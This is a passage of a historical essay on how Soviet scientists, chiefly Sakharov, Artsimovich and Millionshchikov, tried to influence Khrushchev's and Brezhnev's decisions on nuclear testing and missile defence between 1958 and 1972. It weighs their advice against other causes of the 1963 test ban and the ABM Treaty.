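Sakharov first calculated the radiation dose from the carbon-14 that a nuclear explosion produces. A one-megaton explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, whether the energy comes from fission or fusion. Cosmic rays also make carbon-14, and physicists had measured both the rate at which they do so and the amount in living matter. From the ratio of the two, Sakharov calculated how much radiation each new atom would eventually deliver to human tissue. He got 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen per megaton, adding up the exposure of all the generations who would live while the carbon decayed. By his figures, natural radiation gives a person about ten roentgens in a lifetime, so the added dose is minute. It matters only because so many people receive it, and he assumed a future population of thirty billion, more than ten times that of 1958.

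Next he needed the harm that each roentgen does. About 2 per cent of newborns had a hereditary disease, and geneticists attributed a twentieth of these cases to natural radiation. Dividing by the ten roentgens gives:

0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁴ hereditary cases per roentgen

Multiplying population, dose and risk gives about 2,200 hereditary cases per megaton. Sakharov tripled this to 6,600 to allow for cancer, weakened immunity and premature ageing. Radioactive strontium and caesium, which do their damage within a generation or two, added half as much again. He rounded the total to 10,000 people per megaton, or 500,000 for the fifty megatons he believed the nuclear powers had exploded by then. The figure covers illness as well as death, though popular accounts often present it as a death toll.

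Sakharov's argument depends on the assumption that radiation has no safe threshold, so that a tiny dose to billions of people can do as much total harm as a large dose to a few. He supported this for hereditary damage by arguing that a single ionisation can alter a gene, and for cancer partly by citing leukaemia rates among radiologists.

Sakharov's estimate has held up well, partly because its errors cancel. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel checked it against later work. A United Nations committee assumes a world population of ten billion, where Sakharov assumed thirty billion, but the American National Academies put the risk of cancer several times higher than he did. For the 440 megatons that the nuclear powers had exploded in the atmosphere by 1980, Sakharov's carbon-14 figure scales up to three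 million serious cases, while the newer figures give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Both calculations assume that there is no threshold below which radiation is harmless. Nobody will be able to confirm them by counting cases, because the cases are spread so thinly over thousands of years that they cannot be told apart from cancers with other causes.

A few months after Sakharov, the American chemist Linus Pauling published a similar calculation. He expected carbon-14 from thirty megatons of tests to cause gross physical or mental defects in 55,000 children, or about 1,800 per megaton. This is close to Sakharov's 2,200 hereditary cases per megaton, although they counted somewhat different things. They didn't need to meet to reach similar results, because they worked from much the same physics and genetics.

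Sakharov then made a moral argument, which was unusual in a Soviet physics journal. Defenders of testing said that cosmic rays gave people larger doses of radiation than the tests did. He replied that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's deaths, but that this did not make war normal. He added that victims of fallout could never prove what had caused their illness, so nobody would ever be held responsible.

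At Kurchatov's suggestion, Sakharov also wrote a popular version of his technical paper. Kurchatov discussed the two articles twice with Khrushchev, who approved the revised texts in late June 1958. Soviet magazines printed the popular version in several languages for foreign readers, but not for Soviet readers. The technical paper went almost unnoticed in the West, where nobody without access to secret information had heard of Sakharov.

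Such articles were also useful to Khrushchev. On 31 March he had announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other powers did. It had just finished a series of explosions, while the United States and Britain had yet to carry out theirs and said they would talk afterwards. A Soviet scientist's figures for the victims of testing made that answer look callous. Smirnov and Zubok suggest that the physicists' worries may have helped bring about the halt. Kurchatov commissioned the research in 1957, before Khrushchev's announcement, which gives this view some support. But the timing of the halt suggests a more ordinary motive, since the Soviet Union had very little to lose by stopping that month.

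### The Geneva experts and Kurchatov's journey to Yalta

The Western powers did agree to official talks on whether a test ban could be policed. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The geophysicist Evgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team, which included the Nobel-winning chemist Nikolai Semenov and Sakharov's former teacher Igor Tamm. The diplomat Semyon Tsarapkin sat with them.

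The experts agreed on a network of about 170 manned posts on land and ten on ships, which would detect explosions as small as five kilotons. If seismograph readings could have come from either an underground explosion or an earthquake, inspectors would visit the site. Eisenhower accepted the report as a basis for treaty talks and offered to suspend tests for a year from the start of the talks on 31 October.

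The technical agreement lasted less than five months. It relied heavily on a single American underground test. When the United States carried out more that October, the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would look like small bombs. In January 1959 the Americans asked to revise the findings. The Soviet side saw this as an attempt to back out, and the number of inspections became the main dispute for the next four years.

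Meanwhile the American and British tests had gone on through the summer of 1958, and Khrushchev ordered his own weapons laboratories to prepare to resume. Sakharov thought that reversing course so soon would destroy other countries' trust in Soviet promises. In September he took five proposals to Kurchatov, whom he regarded as the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023) reprints the page of the *Memoirs* that lists them:

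1. Do not test for at least a year after Khrushchev's announcement, since the Americans and British had said that a year was all they needed.
2. Redesign the devices awaiting a test so that the armed forces could deploy them without one.
3. Give up the rule that no device could enter service untested.
4. Invest in computers, so that calculation could replace many tests.
5. Develop experiments that model how parts of a weapon work without a full explosion.

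Four of Sakharov's five points were about how to keep a nuclear arsenal without testing it. The United States later maintained its own arsenal in much the same way. Sakharov was trying to remove the technical case for resuming tests, which would have left Khrushchev with only the political case.

Kurchatov broadly agreed. Although he was ill and needed his doctors' permission to fly, he went to see Khrushchev, who was on holiday at Yalta. Khrushchev refused to cancel the tests. Sakharov never learned what the two men said, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and never trusted Kurchatov again. This is hearsay, and Kurchatov did not lose public favour, since he addressed the Supreme Soviet in January 1960, three weeks before he died. The *Memoirs* place the new tests a couple of months after the conversation, whereas sakharov.space dates their resumption to 30 September. If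 the September date is right, Kurchatov was asking Khrushchev to cancel explosions that were only days or weeks away.

By November all three powers had finished their planned tests and stopped. None tested again until the autumn of 1961.

### The note to Khrushchev in July 1961

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would soon resume. He had not invited discussion, but Sakharov passed him a note during the meeting. According to sakharov.space, Sakharov argued that new tests would favour the United States, which would use the opportunity to improve its weapons, and asked whether they would irreparably harm the test-ban talks and disarmament. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* calls him the only one present who objected openly.

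Khrushchev answered in front of everyone at the dinner that followed, speaking for at least half an hour. He said that someone could be a good scientist and know nothing about politics. In his view, Sakharov should make and test bombs and leave policy to the specialists, who had to negotiate from strength. Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" and not the head of the government if he listened to people like Sakharov.

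Khrushchev was responding to the note's politics. He said the military balance was none of Sakharov's business, but did not dispute his assessment of it. Beria had taken roughly the same view of Kapitsa's advice in 1945. The scientists' expertise gave them access to the leadership, but Khrushchev also used its limits as a reason to ignore their advice on other subjects.

Khrushchev also wanted to frighten the West. The quarrel over Berlin was at its height, and in August the East German government began to build the Wall. The Soviet government gave French testing as its reason for resuming tests. Semenov's son-in-law, writing in Physics Today (1990), called this excuse contrived and the tests "a raw show of force". Sakharov warned that testing would damage the talks, but this was unlikely to change Khrushchev's mind because he had already decided to accept that damage.

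Sakharov obeyed. His group began work on a new device in the middle of July and finished its design report by 24 October. The design allowed for a hundred megatons, but Sakharov chose to test it at half that yield to reduce the fallout. On 30 October a bomber dropped the device over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The explosion is still the largest humans have caused. Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, two of the bomb's designers, wrote in the Wilson Center bulletin that it never had any military significance. By Sakharov's rule of ten thousand victims per megaton, the bomb would harm half a million people, as many as he had estimated in 1958 for all earlier tests combined.

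### The duplicate test of 1962

Sakharov kept his place after the quarrel. At a Kremlin banquet in 1962 he sat between Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev, who hugged him in front of the assembled leadership, according to *Patriotic Work*, a London Review of Books review of his *Memoirs*.

That September the government planned two very large atmospheric tests. The country now had two rival weapons institutes, and each had built a device of nearly the same design. Sakharov argued that nobody would learn anything from the second test once the first device had exploded. TIME reports that he feared the second test would kill hundreds of thousands of people, which is the toll his formula gives for a bomb of twenty megatons or more.

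Whether one test duplicated another was a question for weapons designers, so this time Sakharov was not trespassing on politics. He appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister then in charge of nuclear weapons. When that failed, he telephoned Khrushchev, who was travelling in Central Asia and passed the question to Frol Kozlov, his deputy in the Party. Kozlov did not stop the test. Sakharov put his head on the table and wept. "A terrible crime had been committed, and I couldn't prevent it!" he wrote, in a passage that the American Institute of Physics quotes.

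This refusal is the hardest to explain by Khrushchev's foreign policy, because the first test had already made whatever impression abroad the second could make. The ministry was more likely the obstacle, since it would have had to tell one of its institutes that its work was for nothing. Sakharov could reach Khrushchev by telephone within a day, but Khrushchev was not interested enough to overrule the people in charge, so Sakharov was left arguing with the ministry.

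### Two ways round the inspection quarrel

By 1962 the test-ban talks had stalled over the number of inspections. Washington wanted enough to deter secret underground tests, but Moscow regarded foreign inspectors near its military sites as spies. Scientists contributed to two proposals for ending the deadlock.

At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed unmanned seismic stations to help verify a test ban. An international body would supply seismographs in sealed boxes that nobody could open without leaving a trace. The host country would install them in its earthquake zones and return them periodically so that foreign experts could read the recordings. No foreigners would have to live at a post on Soviet soil. Because instruments close to an earthquake identify it more reliably than distant ones, the stations would also leave fewer doubtful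 events to inspect.

The Soviet government quickly took up the scientists' proposal. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and offered three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. No other episode shows so close a match between what scientists proposed and a Soviet position. But the idea may have come from the government, which may have cleared its delegates to try out a concession it was already considering.

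The stations did not settle the matter, because the Americans wanted inspections as well. A seismograph could pick up a suspicious event, but someone still had to visit the site to look for signs of an explosion. The Americans had asked for eight to ten inspections a year and came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three. In the spring of 1963 he complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he understood that the Americans would settle for that number, and that they had then asked for more.

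The other solution was to leave underground tests out of the treaty. Western leaders had proposed versions of this for years. Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, Kennedy and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan repeated the offer in September 1961, and in August 1962 their governments put forward a draft treaty that would have allowed tests only underground. Moscow rejected all three proposals.

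In Sakharov's account, his colleague Adamsky reminded him of the old American proposal. Sakharov liked it and took it to Slavsky, who promised to mention it to Yakov Malik, a deputy foreign minister. Slavsky later told him that the idea had aroused great interest higher up. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced in East Berlin that he would accept such a ban. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text in ten days that month, and the three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

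The American Institute of Physics says that Sakharov "finally succeeded in convincing" the leadership, and von Hippel writes that this time it listened to him. Von Hippel cites Sakharov's *Memoirs*, but they cannot establish this because Sakharov did not see what happened between Malik and Khrushchev. The leaders also did not need a physicist to tell them about a proposal that had been made in Geneva. If Sakharov added anything, it was probably the knowledge that the weapons ministry could accept the proposal. Slavsky had ignored him over the duplicate test but was now willing to pass on his message, presumably because a partial ban would let the ministry go on designing and testing bombs.

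This also explains much of why the partial ban was adopted and the sealed stations were not. Each side could already detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders, chiefly by collecting radioactive debris from the air, so the treaty required neither stations nor inspectors. It also restricted the weapons makers very little. The stations were part of a plan for a complete ban, which would have required both sides to stop using test explosions to develop new warheads and to agree on how many foreign inspectors to admit. Seismologists set up stations near the Soviet test site in 1986, under a different Soviet leader.

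### Why Khrushchev signed

Several things had changed by 1963 besides the advice. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought both governments close to nuclear war, and von Hippel, like Smirnov and Zubok, thinks it sobered them. It surely made Khrushchev readier for an agreement, but it does not explain why he chose a partial ban. After the crisis he first offered a complete ban with inspections, and he accepted the partial one only when that failed.

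The test series may matter more. Von Hippel puts the total yield of Soviet tests from 1958 to 1962 at 236 megatons, against 77 for the United States, Britain and France together. Khrushchev stopped testing in March 1958, in November 1958 and at the end of 1962, each time after his laboratories had finished a large series. By 1963 they had done the atmospheric tests they most wanted and could continue underground. This explains the timing of all three halts without any influence from the scientists. But Khrushchev could have paused again without signing a treaty, which would make it much more awkward to resume testing.

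Adamsky and Smirnov reject a related claim, popular in Russia, that the fifty-megaton explosion forced the West to make concessions. They note that the talks went on for nearly two more years, though they allow that the bomb may have helped indirectly. A stronger objection is that it was Khrushchev who conceded in 1963, when he accepted the terms the West had been offering.

China's influence on the treaty is harder to judge. In June 1959 Moscow withheld a sample atomic bomb it had promised Beijing, citing the test-ban talks. By 1963 the two Communist parties were openly attacking each other. Talks with a Chinese delegation in Moscow collapsed that July as the treaty was taking shape, and Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud. Some historians think Khrushchev hoped to isolate China or hinder its bomb program. At the least, he no longer had much of an alliance with China to protect by refusing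 Washington. But China would not sign, so the treaty could not stop it from testing, and it exploded its first bomb in 1964.

Public alarm over fallout had been growing since the Bravo test, which made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat severely ill and killed one of them. Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, describes a petition against atmospheric testing that Pauling and his allies took to 11,000 scientists, and a survey in St. Louis that collected 320,000 baby teeth and found radioactive strontium in them. This pressure bore mainly on Western governments. Soviet citizens could not organise a campaign, and their government had kept Sakharov's popular article from them. The pressure reached Khrushchev indirectly, through his wish to look like the more peaceful side to neutral countries. The form of the treaty fits this public concern very well, since the ban ended the fallout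 but allowed the arms race to continue.

These reasons together would probably have brought Khrushchev to something like the 1963 treaty without Sakharov. He had refused Sakharov's advice in 1958 and 1961, when it would have meant giving up tests he wanted, and took it in 1963, after he had carried them out. Sakharov may still have helped, because a leader who drops a position he has held for years has to know that his own weapons ministry will not fight him, and Khrushchev would have learned this from a message that came up through Slavsky. Evangelista's "at times" fits this case if the claim is only that Sakharov may have helped in this way.

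Sakharov was proud of what he had done and believed that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. He calculated that each hundred megatons not exploded in the atmosphere spared about a million people. He stayed at the weapons laboratory partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in a later crisis. He wrote to the leadership again in 1967, about missile defence, and the authorities removed him from secret work the following year.

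## Artsimovich, Millionshchikov and the limits on missile defence, 1964–1972

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began building a ring of interceptor missiles around Moscow. From 1964 American scientists tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that both countries would be safer without such systems. At first the Soviet scientists refused to consider the idea. In May 1972 Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited each country to two hundred interceptors.

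Scholars cite this reversal more often than any other as evidence that foreign scientists could change Soviet policy. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, wrote that the Americans who met Soviet scientists at Pugwash and in a smaller study group brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". The physicist von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), wrote that two Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, heard the argument in 1964 and then helped persuade their government of it.

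### The argument against missile defence

The American scientists started from deterrence, the idea that neither side would attack if the other could be sure of destroying it in return. A missile defence weakens that assurance. If one country can stop some of the incoming warheads, the other will want to send more. It can build more missiles, put several warheads on each one, or add decoys, usually for less than the interceptors cost. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead and may look the same on radar.

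Suppose, using invented figures, that country A thinks it must be able to land 100 warheads on country B to deter it. B has no defence, so A builds 100 warheads. B then buys 200 perfect interceptors at $10 million each, a total of $2 billion. A responds by building 40 more warheads at $5 million each and giving every warhead four decoys at $0.5 million each.

- A's 140 warheads and 560 decoys present B with 700 objects that look alike.
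- B's interceptors destroy 200 of the 700, which on average will include 40 warheads.
- The other 100 warheads land, as they would have done before.
- A has spent $480 million to cancel a defence that cost $2 billion.

A does not know how well the interceptors work, so it has assumed they work perfectly. If half of them fail, B destroys only 20 warheads and the other 120 land. B has then spent $2 billion on a defence and is hit by 20 more warheads than if it had built nothing. B also cannot be sure whether A built the extra warheads to get through the defence or to strike first, so it may build more of its own.

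American planners treated the Moscow system much as A does here. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff, who wrote in May 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the system. Its designers had prepared for only six or seven incoming missiles. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, nevertheless planned massive nuclear strikes on the interceptor sites, so even a weak defence attracted more weapons.

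The conclusion depends on prices. If interceptors in the example cost $1 million and B's radars could pick out the decoys, B would spend $200 million and A would need $1 billion of new warheads to regain its position. Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led the American side of the study group, knew this. At the Moscow meeting of December 1967, which Kapitsa attended, he said his worries included improvements in defensive technology and changes in the relative cost of offence and defence. He also admitted that the argument against missile defence had so far proved inconclusive, because both governments now meant to build at least a light system.

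The National Security Archive's record shows that Soviet participants raised other objections there. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, did not believe that defences led to better missiles. He said designers would keep improving range, accuracy, explosive power and reliability whatever the other side did, and a defence could affect only the number of missiles. Later events partly supported his view. The 1972 treaty removed most of the defences that multiple warheads were supposed to defeat, but both countries kept adding multiple warheads for the rest of the decade.

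Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general, attacked the compromise of a "thin" defence. He said a system thin enough to preserve the balance between the two sides would be a cobweb and stop nothing. The Americans had no good answer. They wanted no defence at all, and had accepted a thin one because Washington had decided to build it.

### Two academicians and their posts

Artsimovich (1909–1973) ran the Soviet programme on controlled fusion, the attempt to draw usable power from the reaction that drives a hydrogen bomb. He headed the Academy's department of general physics and astronomy and sat on its Presidium. Millionshchikov (1913–1973) specialised in mechanics and had been deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the country's main nuclear research centre. By the 1960s he was a vice-president of the Academy and chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee. From 1967 he also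 presided over the legislature of the Russian republic, a largely ceremonial office.

Kapitsa and Sakharov had to write or telephone to get a leader's attention. Millionshchikov dealt with the Party apparatus as part of his job, because Soviet scientists needed its permission to meet foreigners. He was therefore a more regular source of information about American thinking than either of them, but he had more to lose by arguing for positions his superiors disliked.

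### The first rejection

An American official raised the proposal with the Soviet government before the scientists did. Nazarkin (2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who had lunch on 16 January 1964 with William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster said that both nations could renounce major ABM systems, and estimated that such a system would cost at least $15–20 billion.

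Pugwash met at Udaipur, in India, at the end of that month. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had recently directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argued there for a ban on missile defence. He and his colleagues had a second opportunity when a smaller group, which became known as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, first met off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. According to Kubbig, scientists had suggested such a group at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow because the conferences were not suited to detailed work. *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's papers, records that the Ford Foundation began to fund it in 1963 and that Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation.

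Millionshchikov later said that his side had opposed Ruina's proposal and did not think it even needed analysis, because they assumed that nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive weapons. He said they could not have put the idea to the Soviet public, "let alone to ourselves", when memories of the destruction of the Second World War were still so vivid.

The Soviet delegates also had a strategic reason to refuse. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. A ban on defences alone would have left that lead in place and denied the Soviet Union the one thing that might reduce its effect. The delegates could therefore have understood the American argument and still rejected it.

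### Kosygin and Sakharov in 1967

The premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended missile defence at a press conference in London in February 1967. He said that a system which prevents an attack does not cause an arms race. He acknowledged that it might cost more than an offensive system, but said its purpose was to save lives.

Kosygin took the same position with President Johnson in June, when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, explained over lunch that if the Soviet Union built defences, the United States would have to add offensive missiles. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin turned red, struck the table and said that defence was moral and offence immoral. The account of his anger rests on McNamara's memory alone, but Kosygin had argued the same position in London. Three years of argument from American scientists and at least one approach to Dobrynin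 had not changed it.

Four weeks later, on 21 July 1967, the Soviet scientist Sakharov wrote to Mikhail Suslov, a senior member of the Politburo, to say that the Americans were right. He urged the government to take them at their word and accept a moratorium on missile defence by both sides, and warned that a race in these systems would make nuclear war more likely. He enclosed an article explaining the danger to ordinary readers and asked permission to publish it in a Soviet newspaper.

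The leadership did not act on the letter, and the authorities blocked the article. The following year Sakharov included his views on missile defence in a long essay on peace and intellectual freedom. The essay circulated in typescript and reached the West, and the authorities removed him from secret work because of it.

Sakharov, whom the state kept away from Pugwash, recalled in his *Memoirs* that he and other weapons specialists had discussed missile defence during the 1960s. By his account, most of them concluded that a rival with comparable resources could always overcome a defence for less than it cost to build, and that deploying one could upset the strategic balance. If his memory was accurate, the American case had supporters inside the Soviet weapons laboratories who did not need to hear it from Artsimovich or Millionshchikov. Sakharov and Pauling had likewise reached similar estimates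 of fallout without meeting.

Sakharov's approach may also help explain why he failed. He asked Suslov to reverse a position the premier had publicly defended a few weeks before, and to let Soviet readers debate it. Millionshchikov, who was trying to arrange a meeting on the same subject that summer, asked for much less.

### Permission from the top

The National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) includes an American intelligence report from that autumn, marked as unevaluated, which describes how hard it was to arrange the meeting. In late 1966 Millionshchikov thought he could invite some Americans to Moscow to discuss missiles, but officials refused him clearance under a general prohibition on such meetings. He blamed the growing war in Vietnam. In June 1967 he said that the talks were urgent but that obstacles remained. Approval came in September,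 too late for the Americans to travel, and a Soviet colleague told them it had come "from the top". The two sides then agreed to meet from 28 to 30 December.

The Party had controlled these contacts from the start. According to Evangelista's article *The paradox of state strength*, a proposed scientists' meeting on nuclear tests was on the agenda of the Central Committee's Secretariat on 2 August 1957, weeks after the first Pugwash conference. Ordinarily the Academy suggested the delegates and the Secretariat approved them. The Party also usually approved delegations' instructions in advance and expected a written report afterwards. In a 1972 memorandum, Millionshchikov described this reporting as unofficially informing the government.

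In December 1967 several men from some of those bodies listened from the back row of the House of Scientists without joining the discussion. The American minutes give little more than their surnames, from which the National Security Archive has identified most of them. They included the general who liaised between the defence and foreign ministries on disarmament, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, a member of the foreign ministry's staff, and a KGB colonel who worked at the Academy. The Archive identifies a man named Sokolov as the first deputy defence minister, but this is less certain because the surname is so common.

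The Americans had also prepared with their government. *Notes from Washington Meeting*, an unsigned memorandum of 1967, reports that officials briefed the scientists on 5 December. The officials hoped above all that the visit would bring the Soviet Union into official talks. They told the scientists that, if the subject came up, they could properly describe America's new multiple warheads as a response to uncertainty about Soviet defences. George Rathjens gave the Soviet side that explanation three weeks later. He may well have believed it, but a Soviet listener had some reason to treat him as a messenger for his government.

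Unlike the Soviet scientists, the Americans could disagree with their government at the meetings. Ruina and Jerome Wiesner told the Soviet scientists that they had advised Washington against missile defence, and that Wiesner had used an article in a popular magazine to attack its decision to build a thin system. Ruina added that American opponents of missile defence found it hard to argue their case while the Soviet Union was building its own system.

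No Soviet participant spoke against Soviet policy in return. Doty said the United States openly acknowledged having about 2,200 missiles and bombers able to deliver nuclear weapons, and asked at what point the Soviet Union would be willing to level off. Millionshchikov replied that he would like to treat the question more generally, and talked about trust, Vietnam and the Soviet record as a peacemaker. Rathjens pleaded for information about what Soviet systems were for, and got none. In his one recorded comment on missile defence, Artsimovich retorted that the Soviet side did not distinguish thin systems from thick ones, and that perhaps the people who had introduced the distinction should have given it some thought.

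Millionshchikov said that if he recommended these ideas to a leader of his government, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. He said it was too early to take the ideas to the government, but that after careful study the scientists might be justified in making proposals.

This may partly have been an excuse, but a man who expected such an examination could use the meeting to prepare for it. Doty had sent him a statement of American concerns and a list of questions three weeks in advance (Doty 1967). A paper by Wiesner had already circulated in Russian translation, and Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had once advised the foreign ministry, answered it point by point. By the end of the third day the two sides had agreed on a list of problems for further study: how to limit defences, how to weigh them against offensive missiles,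 whether to treat the defence of missile sites separately from that of cities, and what limits the two countries could accept without inspectors on each other's territory.

State control therefore kept the Soviet scientists from saying anything their superiors had not cleared, which makes it hard to tell what they thought. But it also let the American argument reach the General Staff, the arms industry and the foreign ministry in a form they had authorised, without a scientist having to defy anyone. Sakharov could say what he liked to Suslov in a private letter, but Suslov could set the letter aside, whereas officials who had approved a meeting and sent people to it would expect to read a report.

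### Whose position changed

In the minutes, Khvostov, Shchukin and Millionshchikov all remarked with satisfaction that the Americans were now willing to discuss offence and defence together, as the Soviet side had demanded since 1964. Wiesner conceded the point in his paper. The minutes do not record any Soviet participant changing his mind.

The documents show a position changing on only one part of the dispute, and there it moved towards Moscow's. The Soviet scientists did not necessarily cause this change. Wiesner said the American government was already willing to discuss both, and Doty told his hosts that the group's views on these matters were close to the administration's.

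The participants did not think they had achieved much. The geochemist Alexander Vinogradov complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Less than five years later, Millionshchikov's memorandum claimed a part in six, including the 1963 test ban, which was already in force when Vinogradov spoke. Vinogradov was presumably thinking of the complete ban that the scientists had wanted. Even so, the contrast suggests that people may claim too much credit for a treaty once it has succeeded.

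### From the talks to the treaty

On 27 June 1968 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles. The US State Department's Office of the Historian writes that Soviet leaders had delayed formal talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, on the eve of a joint announcement, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the negotiations did not open until November 1969, in Helsinki.

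By then the Soviet position on defence had changed a good deal. In April 1970 the Americans offered, as one option, to let each side protect only its capital, and the Soviet delegation accepted within days. In December it proposed a treaty on missile defence alone, with offensive weapons left for later. The Soviet side had rejected the same order when Ruina proposed it in 1964, but now the American government insisted on dealing with the two together. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to work on a defence treaty along with some limits on offensive missiles.

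The ABM Treaty, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, banned missile defences covering a country's whole territory. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one at a field of land-based missiles, with no more than a hundred interceptors at each. It also restricted radars. Each country would check the other's compliance from outside its territory, mainly with satellites. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers.

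Some of this resembles the discussion of December 1967. Doty had suggested then that the easiest limit to imagine was an equal number of interceptors and radars on each side. The agreed list had separated cities from missile sites and included the question of what the two sides could do without inspectors. But Doty and his colleagues also advised Washington, so their ideas could have entered the treaty through the American delegation. Henry Kissinger had sat beside Doty in Moscow, and by 1969 was President Nixon's national security adviser. In June 1972 he told Congress that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

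Shchukin may be the most likely Soviet carrier of the argument. In 1967 he repeated at length why improving one's defences was always right and perfectly moral. Two years later he was on the Soviet delegation to the official talks, where he helped negotiate the limits. He had been at the Moscow meeting, he understood the technology, and as deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission he had access to the people who built the weapons. But he was also an official who would defend whatever policy the Politburo set. His change of position is well documented, but there is little evidence of why he made it.

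Much less evidence connects Artsimovich and Millionshchikov to the decision. Papers from the time show that Millionshchikov heard the argument in 1964, pressed for more talks in 1966 and 1967, and presided when officials came to listen. According to a comment attached to the intelligence report, Soviet scientists had argued for arms talks throughout 1967, and for heading off a race in missile defence, but complained that the military opposed them and always seemed to have better access to Kosygin. This suggests that they had tried to persuade him and had so far failed.

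The further claim, that the two men persuaded the leadership between 1967 and 1970, comes mainly from people who were not there. Evangelista interviewed Ruina in 1988 and Doty in 1993. Both knew the Soviet scientists well, but they could report only what the scientists had told them or what they themselves had inferred from Soviet behaviour. Artsimovich died in March 1973 and Millionshchikov that May, a year after the treaty was signed and before a Soviet participant could have published a candid account. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many of the relevant papers remain classified and that Evangelista's is still the only study to examine the Soviet group in depth.

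### Other reasons to accept limits

The Moscow system did not work well. If Soviet engineers knew that a handful of missiles could defeat it, the leadership had a good reason to lose interest whatever the Americans said. The Soviet Union installed sixty-four interceptors, fewer than it had planned. But it could have stopped building without signing a treaty, so technical failure explains the slowdown better than it explains why the Soviet Union gave up the right to build a better system later.

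Cost has a similar weakness as an explanation. An American official at the December 1967 briefing put Soviet military spending at 10 per cent or more of national output. He thought Kosygin saw the difficulty but was not sure that Brezhnev and the generals did. Yet Kosygin had said in London that missile defence was worth the expense, so he had known about the cost and discounted it. The leadership also did not use the treaty to save money on missiles generally. The 1972 agreement left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers to America's 1,054.

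The American programme is a stronger explanation for the Soviet change of policy. In September 1967 McNamara announced a thin defence, officially against China, but Soviet scientists said privately that they thought it was aimed at the Soviet Union. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted to pay for it, and Gromyko made his announcement three days later. Supporters of missile defence took this as proof that strength had made Moscow willing to negotiate. Three days is very little time for a Politburo to reverse its policy, so the vote probably did not cause the change. But the programme had been announced nine months earlier, and in 1969 Nixon redesigned it to protect American missile fields. Soviet leaders could expect American radars and computers to be better than their own, so a treaty would hold back the side likely to win a race.

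The military's interests had also shifted. The air defence forces stood to lose from a limit on interceptors, though the treaty let them keep the Moscow system. The rocket forces stood to gain because their missiles would face almost no defences. In 1964 the Soviet Union had too few missiles for this to matter much. By 1970 it had roughly as many as the United States, and a limit on defences protected the value of the missiles it had built over the decade.

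All of this could have happened without Soviet leaders accepting the scientists' argument. They could have wanted to stop an American defence while still believing that their own was harmless and moral, and a treaty that stopped the American system but spared most of theirs would have suited them. Their quick acceptance in April 1970 of a limit to national capitals fits that reading, since it would have let them keep what they had and obliged the Americans to start again around Washington.

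But the competitive explanation leaves out how Soviet leaders came to fear an American defence. They had to believe that it could undermine their ability to retaliate, but in 1967 their premier was still saying that a system which saves lives threatens nobody. Somebody had to tell them otherwise, or at least give them respectable grounds for dropping their public position. The American scientists had given those grounds to the right officials, in Russian, and Sakharov had separately done the same.

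*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the unofficial talks, if they had any effect at all, were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits and to be enthusiastic about them, but not for the final outcome. The conclusion about the outcome seems right, given how many other reasons both governments had by 1972. But "necessary" is too strong for the talks' effect on the negotiators, because Soviet weapons designers had reached the same conclusions without them. The radical change Kubbig describes did take place, between Glassboro in 1967 and the spring of 1970. The American scientists probably made it easier, and Millionshchikov did more than anyone else on the Soviet side to give them a hearing, but no document yet published shows that he or Artsimovich changed a leader's mind.

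## Velikhov and Gorbachev's decisions on testing and space weapons, 1983–1989

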